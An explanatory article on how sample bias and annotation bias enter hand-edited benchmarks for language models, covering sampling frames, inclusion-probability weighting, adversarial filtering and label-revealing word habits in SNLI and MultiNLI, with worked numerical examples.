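# Sample bias and annotation bias in hand-edited benchmark datasets for language models

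## What a hand-edited benchmark is and where bias can enter

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each test question, called an item, has a text and a label, which is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the label. A model that gets 430 of 500 items right has an accuracy of 86%.

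To make a hand-edited benchmark, people take existing text, such as encyclopedia articles, photo captions or exam questions, and change it until it can serve as a test. Many teams work this way, though some write their items from scratch. Existing text is more varied than what a few writers could invent, and because a person made each change on purpose, the team knows what the right answer should be. But people choose both the sentences and the changes, and either choice can introduce bias. It can correlate with the right answer, or make the items unlike the language they are meant to represent.

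Consider a hypothetical benchmark, with invented numbers, that tests whether language models can tell true statements from false ones. A team takes 1,000 true sentences from an encyclopedia, leaves 500 unchanged and labels them "true". Editors make the other 500 false, for example by changing "The bridge opened in 1932" to "The bridge opened in 1957". The model sees one sentence at a time and answers "true" or "false", so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

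Suppose a model scores 86% on those 1,000 sentences. People usually take the score as a sign that the model is good at spotting falsehoods, and the score is valid if that inference is right. The first step of the inference is from the questions in the set to the wider population of similar questions. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy". *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, adds a second, longer step from similar questions to the ability itself. Its example is a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. The scores barely change between runs, but the top models are the ones that trained on the site, so the benchmark measures memory for particular solutions.

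Real benchmarks seem to have the same problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were more like rankings on reasoning tests than rankings on other bias tests. Correlations between rankings are indirect evidence, but developers who report BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias may well be measuring something else.

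### Four kinds of hand editing

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The task seldom arises in ordinary text, as Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) note in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, so researchers often pay people to write the pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) did this with about 2,500 online workers to build the SNLI dataset, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker read a photo caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo ("There are animals outdoors"), one possibly true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick") and one definitely false ("The pets are sitting on a couch"). The original caption was the premise,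 and the worker's new captions were the hypotheses. Later work found that the wording of a hypothesis often gives away its label.

Changing a true sentence into a false one gives the editor fewer choices. The real dataset most similar to the invented benchmark is FEVER, a set of 185,445 claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into short claims and then altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, replacing something with a similar thing, replacing it with a dissimilar one, making them more general, or making them more specific. Not every alteration made a claim false. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend the smallest edit that changes the label. In one of their examples, a sentence correctly describes two chow dogs in a photograph, and changing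 "two" to "three" makes it false.

A minimal pair is even more tightly constrained. Under the strict definition in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the two texts differ in a single token (a word or piece of a word), and only one of them is acceptable. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) gives the example of "The woman laughs" and "The woman laugh". The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence, without asking it a question, and counts the item as correct if the acceptable sentence has the higher probability.

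The last kind is post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft. *Global MMLU* (2024), a 42-language version of a large English exam benchmark, combines machine translation with professional translations and edits. Post-edited items can reflect patterns in the machine's draft as well as the editor's habits. In the English–Hindi data of *StalePO* (2026), post-edited translations kept a formal Hindi word for "enter" where the style guide called for the English word in Hindi letters.

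Some teams now have a model write the items and let people only accept or reject them. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) tests Romanian grammar with both handwritten and machine-written items. It has 493 pairs that linguists wrote and 5,942 that a language model wrote and human checkers accepted. EuroLLM, a large multilingual model, scored 82% on the handwritten pairs and 91% on the machine-written ones. A small model trained on 10 million words of children's video captions scored 73% and 72%, so the machine-written pairs were not easier for every model. Both sets cover the same 50 grammatical phenomena, so EuroLLM's nine-point gap came from how the pairs were written and how strictly people filtered them.

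### The steps of construction

Teams differ in the details, but most hand-edited benchmarks go through seven steps, and a bias can enter at each.

1. Define the ability. For the invented benchmark, the team has to decide whether "spotting falsehoods" covers wrong dates only, or also wrong causes and wrong comparisons. A vague definition opens the door to sample bias, a systematic difference between the chosen items and the population they should represent, because nobody can check a sample against a population that nobody has described. Popa and colleagues drew their list of 50 phenomena from a reference grammar, their own knowledge of Romanian and the lists behind earlier English and Dutch tests.

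2. Draw the source sentences. Sample bias enters most directly here. Thorne and colleagues sampled from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages: 5,000 from a list of the most visited, plus the pages to which those link. Obscure subjects, and everything below the introduction, had little or no chance of selection.

3. Instruct the editors. Instructions and their examples can cause annotation bias, a systematic pattern that the people who write, edit or label items leave behind. An instruction can also work against it. In trials for FEVER, most annotators struggled to negate a claim in any way other than adding "not". Thorne and colleagues redesigned the editing screen to highlight edits containing "not", so as to discourage them.

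4. Edit. Each editor has favourite words and favourite targets, and these add to annotation bias. Sample bias can come back as well. If the editors of the invented benchmark may pick which 500 sentences to falsify, they will probably pick sentences with a date or a number in them, since those are quick to change. The "true" and "false" halves then differ before anyone has edited a word. Assigning sentences to the two halves at random prevents this.

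5. Label. Even when the editor's intention supplies a label, careful teams ask other people to judge the item afresh. Bowman and colleagues collected four further labels for about a tenth of their pairs and accepted a label if three of the five agreed; about 2% of the pairs had no such majority. People slip, which produces random errors. They also follow conventions, which do not average out. Thorne and colleagues told annotators that "Shakira is a Colombian singer" was not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. That is a defensible rule, but a model with a different and equally defensible rule loses the point every time.

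6. Filter. Teams throw out items that are vague, broken or disputed. The annotators of FEVER flagged 6.63% of claims as too vague or ambiguous, and Popa and colleagues left out 20 of 528 handmade items, either because they had flaws or because they lacked a consistent answer. This is usually right, and it is also a second round of sampling. The surviving items are clearer than the language they came from, so scores on them will tend to run high.

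7. Release. The team settles the mix of labels and publishes the set. In FEVER's training data, supported claims outnumber refuted ones by 80,035 to 29,775, while the test set holds 3,333 of each. An even mix makes guessing easy to detect. It is also a sample bias if someone wants to use the score to predict how well a model would find errors in a real encyclopedia, where far fewer than half the sentences are false.

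### Why more data does not remove bias

Gardner and colleagues list annotators' writing habits and skew in the source text as separate causes of gaps in a dataset. A third problem is random label error, where a labeller's mistake is unrelated to the text and to other labellers' mistakes. The three behave very differently as a benchmark grows.

To illustrate sample bias, suppose the invented benchmark draws only on popular pages, which hold 10% of the encyclopedia's sentences, and a model is right on 90% of items from those pages and 70% of items from the rest. Its accuracy over the whole encyclopedia would be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%, but its accuracy on the benchmark would be about 90%. Using 100,000 sentences from popular pages would reduce the random error in the benchmark result but leave it near 90%.

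As an example of annotation bias, suppose the editors used "not" in 250 of the 500 false sentences but only 10 of the 500 true ones. A program that answers "false" whenever it finds "not", and "true" otherwise, gets 250 + 490 = 740 items right without using any facts about the world. If the same editors, working in the same way, produce ten times as many items, the program still scores about 74%. The standard error, which measures the chance variation in a score, falls from 1.4 points to 0.4, so the score looks more reliable but is just as misleading.

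If a random 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is truly right 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%, because it matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. Adding items reduces the scatter around 86% but does not recover the missing four points. Adding labels per item recovers most of them. If three people label each item independently, each with a 5% error rate, the majority is wrong on only about 0.7% of items, and the expected score rises to 89.4%. Five people bring it closer to 90%. This works because random errors seldom coincide. Labellers who share a habit or a rule tend to make the same errors, so extra labels from them do not reduce annotation bias.

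An older simulation supports this contrast. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) corrupted known true labels in two ways and trained a classifier on the results. When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the classifier's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy. When the coders overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high at lower levels of agreement between coders. Dataset size did not markedly change either result. Their classifier was trained on labels from the same coders who labelled the test data, but a current language model may not have been. Such a model can benefit from an editor's habit only if its training data contained a similar one, which is plausible for a habit as common as negating a sentence with "not".

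In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) finds that the usual 95% confidence intervals miss the true value more often on larger benchmarks than on small ones. This happens because adding items does not reduce the variation that comes from the wording of the prompt and the choice of the model that grades the answers. A bias that has not been removed has the same effect, since the interval narrows around the wrong number.

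### How existing benchmarks draw their items

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest picture of current practice. It reviews construct validity in language-model benchmarks, which is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. The review covers 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, selected from 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. A group of 29 experts coded the papers using a common questionnaire.

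Handmade items were the most common kind: 43.3% of the benchmarks contained some. Nearly as many (42.6%) reused items from earlier benchmarks, and 31.2% included items that a language model had generated. Most benchmarks mixed sources. As for how the teams selected items, the categories again overlap:

| How the team selected items | Share of benchmarks using it at least in part |
|---|---|
| Targeted: map out the task, then pick items to cover it | 55.2% |
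| Criterion: keep whatever meets a stated rule | 46.2% |
| Convenience: take what is readily available | 39.3% |
| Random: draw by chance from a defined task space | 17.1% |

About 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling, and about 7.0% used only random selection. These percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Still, a great many papers would have to be miscoded for random selection to be the normal practice.

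Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and draws from each. They also want teams to check the quality and relevance of every item, and they argue that a small, well-drawn set can support stronger conclusions than a large one. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. The contest uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark that borrows its questions cannot predict how well a model handles awkward ones. The sampling advice suits the invented benchmark, since an encyclopedia is a finite list of sentences from which anyone can draw at random. It suits a grammar test less well, because a construction that matters to linguists may be so rare that a random sample would hardly ever include it. In that case it is sensible to pick items deliberately and not present the score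 as an average over ordinary Romanian.

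## Choosing the source sentences

Before any editor starts work, a team that wants 1,000 sentences from an encyclopedia must decide which population the sentences should represent, which list to draw from, what to exclude, and how to draw the sentences.

The population is the full set of sentences to which the score should apply. "Sentences in the encyclopedia" doesn't specify how to weight each sentence. If every sentence counts once, sentences about small villages, beetles and minor footballers will probably make up much of the population. If a sentence counts once each time somebody reads it, sentences about celebrities and current events will make up most of it. A model can do well on one count and badly on the other. Someone who wants to proofread the whole encyclopedia needs the count per sentence, while someone who worries about misled readers needs the count per reading.

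Teams then need a list of sentences to sample from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. This list rarely matches the population. FEVER's list, for instance, covered only the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages.

Exclusion rules remove sentences that would make poor items, such as fragments, quotations and sentences that begin with "he" or "this". These rules are sensible, but each one changes what the sample represents. A ban on opening pronouns, for example, will remove more sentences from biographies than from articles on chemistry. The team can easily check for this by counting how many sentences each rule removes from each topic.

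For a random draw, a computer picks sentences from the numbered list, so each has a known chance of being chosen. Taking the first 1,000 lines of a file is not a random draw. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gives a similar warning about a bank of 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges. The file keeps the order of its five source documents, each covering one legal field or general law, so 74% of the first 2,000 questions are on administrative law. Letting editors choose is even riskier, because they tend to take sentences that are easy to change or look like a good challenge, and nobody knows what chance any given sentence had of being chosen.

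### How unequal selection shifts a score

Suppose the population has N sentences. For sentence i, let yᵢ be the model's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong, or the chance of being right) and let πᵢ be the inclusion probability, the chance that the sentence ends up in the benchmark. The team wants the population mean, ȳ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ. If the benchmark has a fixed number of items, that number equals Σ πᵢ, and the expected benchmark score is

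Σ πᵢyᵢ / Σ πᵢ.

The covariance of inclusion probability and score is the mean of their products minus the product of their means:

Cov(π, y) = (1/N) Σ πᵢyᵢ − π̄ȳ.

Solving this for (1/N) Σ πᵢyᵢ and dividing by the mean inclusion probability π̄ gives

expected benchmark score = ȳ + Cov(π, y) / π̄.

The last term is the bias. It is zero when every sentence has the same chance of selection, or when the chances differ but are unrelated to the score. It does not depend on the number of items, so a larger benchmark does not reduce it.

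In the invented benchmark, suppose 80% of the encyclopedia's sentences are plain and 20% are hard, and a model has an accuracy of 0.9 on the plain ones and 0.5 on the hard ones. Its accuracy over the population is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Now suppose editors choose from a list of 6,250 sentences, 5,000 plain and 1,250 hard. They prefer hard sentences, so they pick plain ones with probability 0.1 and hard ones with probability 0.4, which gives 500 of each. The model gets 450 plain and 250 hard items right, so its accuracy on the benchmark is 0.70. The formula gives the same difference from the population accuracy, since the mean inclusion probability is 0.16, the covariance is 0.112 − 0.16 × 0.82 = −0.0192, and −0.0192 / 0.16 = −0.12.

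The size of the bias depends on the model as well as the benchmark. A second model, with an accuracy of 0.84 on plain sentences and 0.74 on hard ones, has the same accuracy over the population as the first, 0.82. But it scores 0.79 on the same 1,000 items, which is nine points away from the first model's score.

If the team knows the inclusion probabilities, it can correct the sampling bias by weighting each item by one over its probability. A plain item then gets a weight of 10 and a hard item 2.5. The weighted score is (450 × 10 + 250 × 2.5) / (500 × 10 + 500 × 2.5) = 5,125 / 6,250 = 0.82. The score becomes noisy when some probabilities are tiny, since one item with a probability of 0.001 counts as much as a hundred items with 0.1.

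Weighting cannot correct for sentences that had no chance of selection, because the benchmark contains none of them and the inverse of a zero probability is undefined. Suppose an exclusion rule had removed 15% of the encyclopedia before the editors saw the list, so that the weighted score of 0.82 is the accuracy on the other 85%. If the model's accuracy on the excluded sentences is 0.6, the weighted score is too high by 0.15 × (0.82 − 0.6), or 3.3 points. Without any information about the excluded sentences, the team can only say that the true accuracy lies between 0.85 × 0.82 = 0.70, if the model gets all of them wrong, and 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, if it gets all of them right.

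It also fails when the probabilities are guesses, and this failure is harder to notice. A team that lets editors choose sentences can at least show them a random batch, record which ones they skip, and estimate the probability of selection for each type of sentence. This works only if the editors' choices within a type are unrelated to difficulty.

### A finding that did not survive outside the selected items

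ChaosNLI, a well-known resource for studying disagreement between annotators, provides 100 new labels per item for part of SNLI and part of MultiNLI, a similar inference dataset with more varied text. It includes only the SNLI and MultiNLI items on which exactly three of the original five annotators agreed. About 15% of the items in the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets therefore had an inclusion probability of one, and the rest had a probability of zero.

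Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, tested whether a result from ChaosNLI holds without that rule. In an earlier study, the same researcher had found that annotators disagreed more when the hypothesis contained a logical operator that was not upward monotone. An upward monotone operator, such as "some", lets a reader replace a term with a more general one and keep the sentence true. If "some dogs are running" is true, so is "some animals are running". Words such as "no" reverse the direction, and others, such as "exactly three", block both. The effect size was a Cliff's delta of −0.284 (95% confidence interval −0.332 to −0.235). This means that in random pairs with one item from each group, the item with the non-upward operator had the more divided labels 28.4 percentage points more often than the other way round.

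For the new study Choi applied the same automatic tagger to the full development sets and ranked the items by how many of the five original labels agreed. A negative delta would again have meant more disagreement with non-upward operators. All the deltas came out slightly positive:

| Development set | Items | Cliff's delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9,986 | +0.032 | −0.011 to +0.075 |
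| MultiNLI, same genres as the training data | 10,000 | +0.045 | +0.024 to +0.066 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 9,946 | +0.059 | +0.038 to +0.079 |

Choi decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.10 would not matter, and no interval reaches 0.10. Four further comparisons, which left out items without a majority or merged two of the sets, gave similar results. Among the MultiNLI items in the familiar genres, 30.8% of those with three agreeing labels had a non-upward operator, compared with 35.0% of those with five.

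Tagging errors are a concern because the earlier result was sensitive to them. Choi simulated random tagging errors, which mostly shrank the new effects towards zero. Choi also tagged 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the tagger on 87.5% of them. Adjusting for sentence length, grammatical depth and genre did not change the sign of the effect in MultiNLI.

The old result used the spread of 100 labels and the new one uses five, so only the sign and rough size are comparable. Choi could not link the two measures inside ChaosNLI because every item there has the same agreement on the original five labels. The selection rule is the most plausible reason for the change, since a coarser measure usually weakens an association without reversing it, but 100 labels on a random sample of items would be a better test. People who build an item set from ChaosNLI should describe their results as applying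 only to contested items, because weighting cannot extend them to items that had no chance of selection.

### Skew in the list itself

A perfectly random draw reproduces any skew in the list. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read the papers behind 30 popular question-answering and reading benchmarks and analysed the data of 20 of them. They chose the 30 by citations and by how often developers report results on them for leading models. To analyse the data, they linked the people and places in the items to Wikidata, a public database, and looked up gender, occupation, religion and location.

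Thirteen of the 30 benchmarks started from web sources, and most of the encyclopedic ones used Wikipedia. All the Wikipedia-based sets mentioned far more men than women. One of them, DROP, takes its passages from American football reports and history articles. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from Google searches, 56% of the locations were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 sets with enough data to count. Writers of commonsense questions are free to choose their content, and they also mentioned men more often. In CommonsenseQA, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his" and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers".

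Of the 29 papers that involved human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information about them, and none gave age, gender or ethnicity. Kraft and colleagues therefore could not test whether the makers' backgrounds caused the skew.

Whether these numbers amount to sample bias depends on the population the sample is meant to represent. Kraft and colleagues use a different standard and count a skew as bias when it follows existing inequalities of power. A random sample of Wikipedia biographies would fail their standard even though it represents Wikipedia well. Most people take a question-answering score as a sign of how well a model answers questions in general, and a list with so few names and places from Africa or Asia is a poor sample for that purpose. By the covariance formula, the skew shifts a score only if models are more or less accurate on the over-represented subjects. The study did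 not test this, since it counted names and places without running any models.

Researchers did measure the effect in an older case, machine translation. Until 2019 the main annual competition, WMT, saved money by using each test set in both directions. For Chinese to English, about half of the Chinese input was originally written in Chinese. Human translators had produced the rest from English, and systems had to translate it back. Translated text tends to be simpler, more explicit and less ambiguous than original writing, and people seldom need to translate a translation back into its original language.

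Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the old test sets by original language. Human judges gave nearly every system a higher score on the back-translated half. Their rankings of the systems usually differed little between the two halves, though the correlation was only 0.703 for Turkish to English in 2018. Under BLEU, an automatic score based on overlap with a reference translation, the correlation was as low as 0.106, so the choice of source sentences could largely decide which system won.

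Graham and colleagues also re-examined a 2018 claim that a Chinese–English system had matched human translators. On sentences originally in Chinese, the human translations from the 2018 study averaged 67.1 out of 100 and the best system 64.8. On back-translated sentences, the human translations averaged 70.0 and the best system 73.8. The two had appeared to tie because the 2018 study pooled both halves of the test set. Since each half contained only about 90 different sentences, Graham and colleagues ran a new evaluation with around 900 per system, all originally Chinese and shown in context. The human translations scored higher, 80.3 to 76.5. By then WMT had stopped using back-translated sentences, partly because of an earlier version of this analysis.

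### Keeping the items that a model gets wrong

Some teams use a model to choose which items to keep, a method called adversarial filtering. They collect more candidates than they need, run a model on them, and throw out those that are easy for it. They do this to keep the benchmark hard and to remove items that a model can solve through an artifact, a feature that predicts the label only because of how people made the dataset.

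The best-known general method is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced in building a large test of pronoun resolution. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out the theory and tried it on other datasets. It goes as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, for example 10%, and set that part aside. Use the trained model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
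2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a very simple classifier to predict labels from the embeddings in the training part, and record its predictions for the held-out part. Repeat this for many random splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided that they reach a set threshold.
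5. Go back to step 2 with what is left. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

AFLite does not require anyone to know in advance what the artifacts are. If a simple rule learned from other items predicts an item's label, that item probably shares some regularity with them. The regularity may be an editor's habit, or the item may be a clear and ordinary example of the task, and AFLite cannot distinguish the two cases.

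RoBERTa, a strong model at the time, had 92.6% accuracy on the original SNLI data and 62.6% on the filtered data. When Le Bras and colleagues cut the training set to the same size at random, accuracy fell only to 88.3%, so most of the drop came from which items the filter kept rather than from the smaller training set. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may remove genuinely easy items. The ten-point drop for people suggests that it removed many of these, or that it kept unusually many doubtful items.

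Filtering can also select a question's incorrect options instead of the questions themselves. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) gave models the start of a video caption or how-to article and had them pick the real continuation from four options. A language model generated a large pool of wrong endings. In each round, the researchers trained BERT-Large on part of the data to distinguish real endings from generated ones, then replaced the generated endings it detected in the rest. Human workers then removed wrong endings that seemed realistic. People scored 95.6% on the finished set, and none of the models they tested reached 50%.

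Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 questions, which they did not try on the model. The best-known result was that larger models were less truthful. Filtering against the largest GPT-3 probably did not produce this pattern, because it also appeared in model families that were not used for the filtering. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. However, the filter did affect scores. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that two later GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. It also notes that the GPT-3 version used for the filtering is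 no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection on new questions.

### Whether filtered sets are fair

Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of 1,000 candidate items correctly, and the team keeps only the 300 items that A misses. A scores 0% on this filtered set. B scores 70% if its errors are independent of A's, 50% if it misses half of the 300 items, and 0% if it misses all of them. Since the models are equally accurate on the full set, the gap between their scores on the filtered set only measures how different their mistakes are.

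The covariance formula gives the same result. The inclusion probability is one for A's misses and zero for everything else, with a mean of 0.3. For A, the covariance is 0 − 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.21, and the bias is −0.21 / 0.3, or −70 points. For B, the bias is zero with independent errors and −20 points with the half overlap. Weighting cannot correct these biases because the 700 discarded items had no chance of selection.

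AFLite is less extreme, since it removes what simple classifiers can predict, not everything the model gets right. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much of the unfairness remains. They filtered the evaluation sets of four benchmarks with each of 18 language models in turn, then scored all the models on what was left. Filtering with a stronger model generally made the sets harder for all the models. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but after filtering with the strongest model, none passed 45%, where guessing gives about 33%.

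The ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. A model used as the filter typically fell several places, and none rose. Some of the overall changes in rank are probably noise, as Phang and colleagues point out, because a few items can change a model's rank when all scores lie between 35% and 45%. But noise does not explain why the model used as the filter kept falling.

The HellaSwag results do not rule out that filtering handicaps the model used as the filter. BERT-Large was the filter and still came first, with 47.3%, but it was also the strongest model in the comparison, so a handicap could have narrowed its lead without changing its rank.

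Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left more items on which the human annotators had disagreed. Filtering can concentrate wrong labels in the same way. Suppose 5% of 1,000 true/false labels are wrong and a model answers correctly 90% of the time. It will get 95 of the 950 correctly labelled items wrong, and its 45 correct answers on the 50 mislabelled items will be scored as errors. A team that keeps only these 140 apparent errors raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 32%.

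These experiments used models that are now long out of date, but the problem persists with newer ones. Ovcharov filtered the Ukrainian exam bank by showing Claude Haiku 4.5 the four answer options without the question, in eight random orders, and removing each item it got right five or more times. The models were then tested on the remaining 8,128 items with the question still hidden. Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and most weaker models scored close to chance. However, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, so filtering with one model did not stop stronger models from answering many items from the options alone.

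Scores with the question visible are more relevant to fairness. Haiku correctly answered 57.5% of a sample of kept items and 80.5% of a sample of removed items, while GPT-5.6 answered 95.8% and 96.0%. Weighting the two groups by size puts Haiku at about 65% on the whole bank, so filtering lowered its score by about seven points. Filtering barely changed GPT-5.6's score, though its near-perfect results left little room for a difference. As with A and B, resemblance to the filter mattered. The more often a model had chosen the same option as Haiku with the question hidden, the more its hidden-question score fell between the removed items and the kept ones. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, or 0.58 without one that answered "A" almost every time.

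Using models to filter questions can also favour those models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept harmful questions only if models from at least two of five families refused them. Refusing is the safe answer, so this rule could raise those families' scores. In an appendix, the paper compares the five families with three models from outside them, and attributes the families' higher scores to the strength of their Claude and GPT models. That may be right, but because the strong models are concentrated in the families used for filtering, the comparison cannot separate the effect of their strength from the effect of the filter.

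### The case for filtering

An item that every model answers correctly costs money to run without helping to tell models apart, and one that has leaked into training data does harm. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, make the best case for removing both. They use seven open models from different organisations instead of one. They call an item easy if all seven answer it correctly with more than 80% confidence, and treat it as leaked if all seven still do so when the question is hidden. They also thin out clusters of near-identical items.

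This shrank ARC, a set of school science questions, by 69%, the exam benchmark MMLU by 43% and CommonsenseQA by 34%. The ranking of 29 models hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau between 0.95 and 0.98 (1 means identical rankings). Gupta and colleagues also compared accuracy with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.845 for ARC, barely rose for MMLU (0.764 to 0.776) and fell slightly for CommonsenseQA (0.666 to 0.660). The smaller datasets clearly take less computation to run, but the gain in agreement with human preferences comes mainly from ARC.

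Rankings stayed the same here, but not in the experiments of Phang and colleagues, because this filtering rule is much milder. Dropping an item that all seven models get right takes one correct answer from each, so it cannot change their order. If two models get 90 and 85 items right out of 100, and the team drops 60 that both got right, the models are left with 30 and 25 out of 40, and the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 12.5. The best model still scored between 74% and 85% on the filtered sets, well above chance, but the absolute scores no longer describe the original population.

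Gupta and colleagues tried without success to remove wrong labels, and acknowledge that these remain a weakness. Seven good models will seldom agree on a wrong label, so the filter tends to keep mislabelled items and remove correctly labelled ones. This raises the share of wrong labels, though by less than selecting the items that a single model fails. If 5% of labels are wrong and the filter removes 43% of the items, all of them correctly labelled, the share rises to about 9%.

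Their practice of keeping a random 10% of the easy items, and marking them as easy, is worth copying. Each of these items has a known inclusion probability of 0.1, so anyone who wants the score on the easy part of the original benchmark can give them a weight of ten. Users can't do this if a team discards all its easy items.

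## Editing sentences by hand and instructing the editors

Editors turn the source sentences into benchmark items. They know which label each finished item must have, and this affects how they word it. An editor who needs a false sentence may add "not" or change a number, while one who needs a true sentence may only drop a detail. When such habits differ between labels, a model can guess the label without doing the task.

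### Clues in SNLI and MultiNLI

The best-known evidence dates from 2018. Workers wrote each hypothesis in SNLI and MultiNLI to fit a given label. The label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so it should not be predictable from the hypothesis alone.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that looks only at words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test labels right. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% for the genres in the training data and 52.3% for the others. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

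To find the words that gave labels away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

This is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count so that rare words could not top the list by luck. Each label had its own vocabulary, which suggests how the workers went about writing:

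| Label | Typical words | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replace something specific with something general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, favorite, because | Add a plausible detail, cause or purpose |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Negate the premise, or name something incompatible with it |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is a quick way to contradict the many photographs of dogs.

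No single word accounts for much of the 67%. In SNLI, each of the five words most typical of contradictions occurs in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so banning a few words would have changed little. Length was also a clue to the label. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some workers apparently made entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

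Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into items that fastText got right and items it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three leading models of the time, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of that gap may come from items that are difficult for other reasons. The score on the hard part is still far above guessing, so the model was also using the premises.

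Deleting the easy items to remove one bias can create another. If a team removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels instead. SNLI can be biased even if every item in it is correct, because the bias is in the mix of items.

Better classifiers detect more clues to the label. In *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on SNLI's hypotheses alone, and it reached 71.6% accuracy. Current models may have learned these clues too, because SNLI has been public since 2015 and many of them have probably trained on it.

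### How a mild preference becomes a clue

Even a weak habit in a writer can leave a strong clue. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple model. Suppose a word is equally common under both labels in unbiased data. A writer thinks of items one at a time and keeps each one unless it pairs the word with the "wrong" label, in which case the writer rejects it with probability r and thinks of another.

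In the invented benchmark, suppose the word is "only" and the editors associate it with falsehood. Of 200 candidate sentences with "only", 100 are false and 100 are true. The editors keep all 100 false ones but reject 46 of the true ones, so r is 0.46. Of the 154 sentences left, 100 are false, which is 65%. In general, the share of items with the word that have the favoured label is

½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

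The word predicts the label 50% of the time when r is zero and 100% of the time when r is one. An editor who accepts more than half of the unwelcome sentences can therefore still produce a word that predicts the label 65% of the time.

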